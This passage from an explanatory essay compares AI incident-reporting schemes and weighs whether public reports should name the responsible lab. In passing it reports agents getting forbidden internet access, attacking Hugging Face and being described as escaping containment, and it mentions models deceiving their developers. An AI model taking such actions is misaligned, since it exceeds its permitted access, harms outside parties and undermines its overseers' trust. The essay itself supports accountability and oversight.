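| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | Incidents and hazards in the news | The public | Running |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Mostly incidents already reported elsewhere | The public, after editors review them | Running |
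| OpenAI's procedure | OpenAI, voluntarily | Misaligned behavior | The public, within 6 or 12 business days, or longer for complex cases | Running since September 2026 |

Many of the incidents in this year's disclosures probably fall outside California's law. Nobody died or was hurt in the break-ins at Hugging Face or at the organizations in Anthropic's tests. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that points to a greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, has a similar gap. The Next Web points out that the incident in which agents filled a dead website with messages doesn't fit any of the code's categories well.

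Under the EU code, the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never reviews its test runs may never have to report anything. It can also be hard to establish when a company became aware. At OpenAI, an internal team saw a model getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the company says the significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in July. A rule requiring labs to search their records, as Anthropic searched its own, would do more to fix these problems than a shorter deadline.

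In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way for labs to do so, according to Hoefer. NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents the day after. The FRONTIER Act would legally require developers to report critical safety incidents, CFO Dive notes, but it hasn't become law.

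All of these rules concern companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a computer worm could run on AI models anyone can download. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might know no more about it than the victims did.

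### With or without the lab's name

Public reports can help people tell labs apart. The hospital administrator wants to know whether an incident came from a training method that her supplier also uses or from a mistake at one company, and she can't learn that from a confidential file in Sacramento or Brussels. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same facts. Public reports also help victims, let researchers check a lab's account, and give careful labs a chance to show that they are careful.

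Public reports don't help people tell labs apart if some labs report more fully than others. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's own safety documents and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for more of them because it published more detail, but someone who judged labs by that count would conclude that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's and that Google's never do.

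After a serious incident, a lab that publishes a careful report about a milder one can't count on readers or databases to distinguish the two. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), a software-generated entry in the OECD monitor based on a news article, describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents together as having escaped their controlled environments. Anthropic had said that its models never deliberately tried to escape.

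Confidential reporting avoids this problem, and it should bring in far more reports of near misses, as it has in aviation. Two of the incidents in METR's catalogue came from companies that shared them anonymously. Confidentiality also keeps details of unfixed security flaws away from people who would exploit them. Its main drawback is that customers can't reward careful labs or leave careless ones. A regulator might also go easy on a company if nobody else can see what the regulator knows.

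A common compromise is to collect reports in confidence and publish a summary without names. California will do this every year from 2027. The summaries will be useful to researchers, but could spread blame further than a report that names the lab would. If the administrator reads that "one developer" lost control of a model, she has to raise her estimate of the risk at every lab, including her own supplier. Something similar happened in July, when nobody knew for several days whose agent had attacked Hugging Face.

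In the invented numbers, the lab at fault might lose only 10 from an anonymous summary, the same as each of its rivals. Anonymity encourages labs to report, but it gives them less reason to prevent the next incident. It would be better to name the lab when its model has harmed someone outside the company, and to leave names out of reports on near misses. In both cases the published account should give the cause. If the administrator reads that a contractor left an internet connection open, she can ask her own supplier about that risk, even if she never finds out which lab it was.
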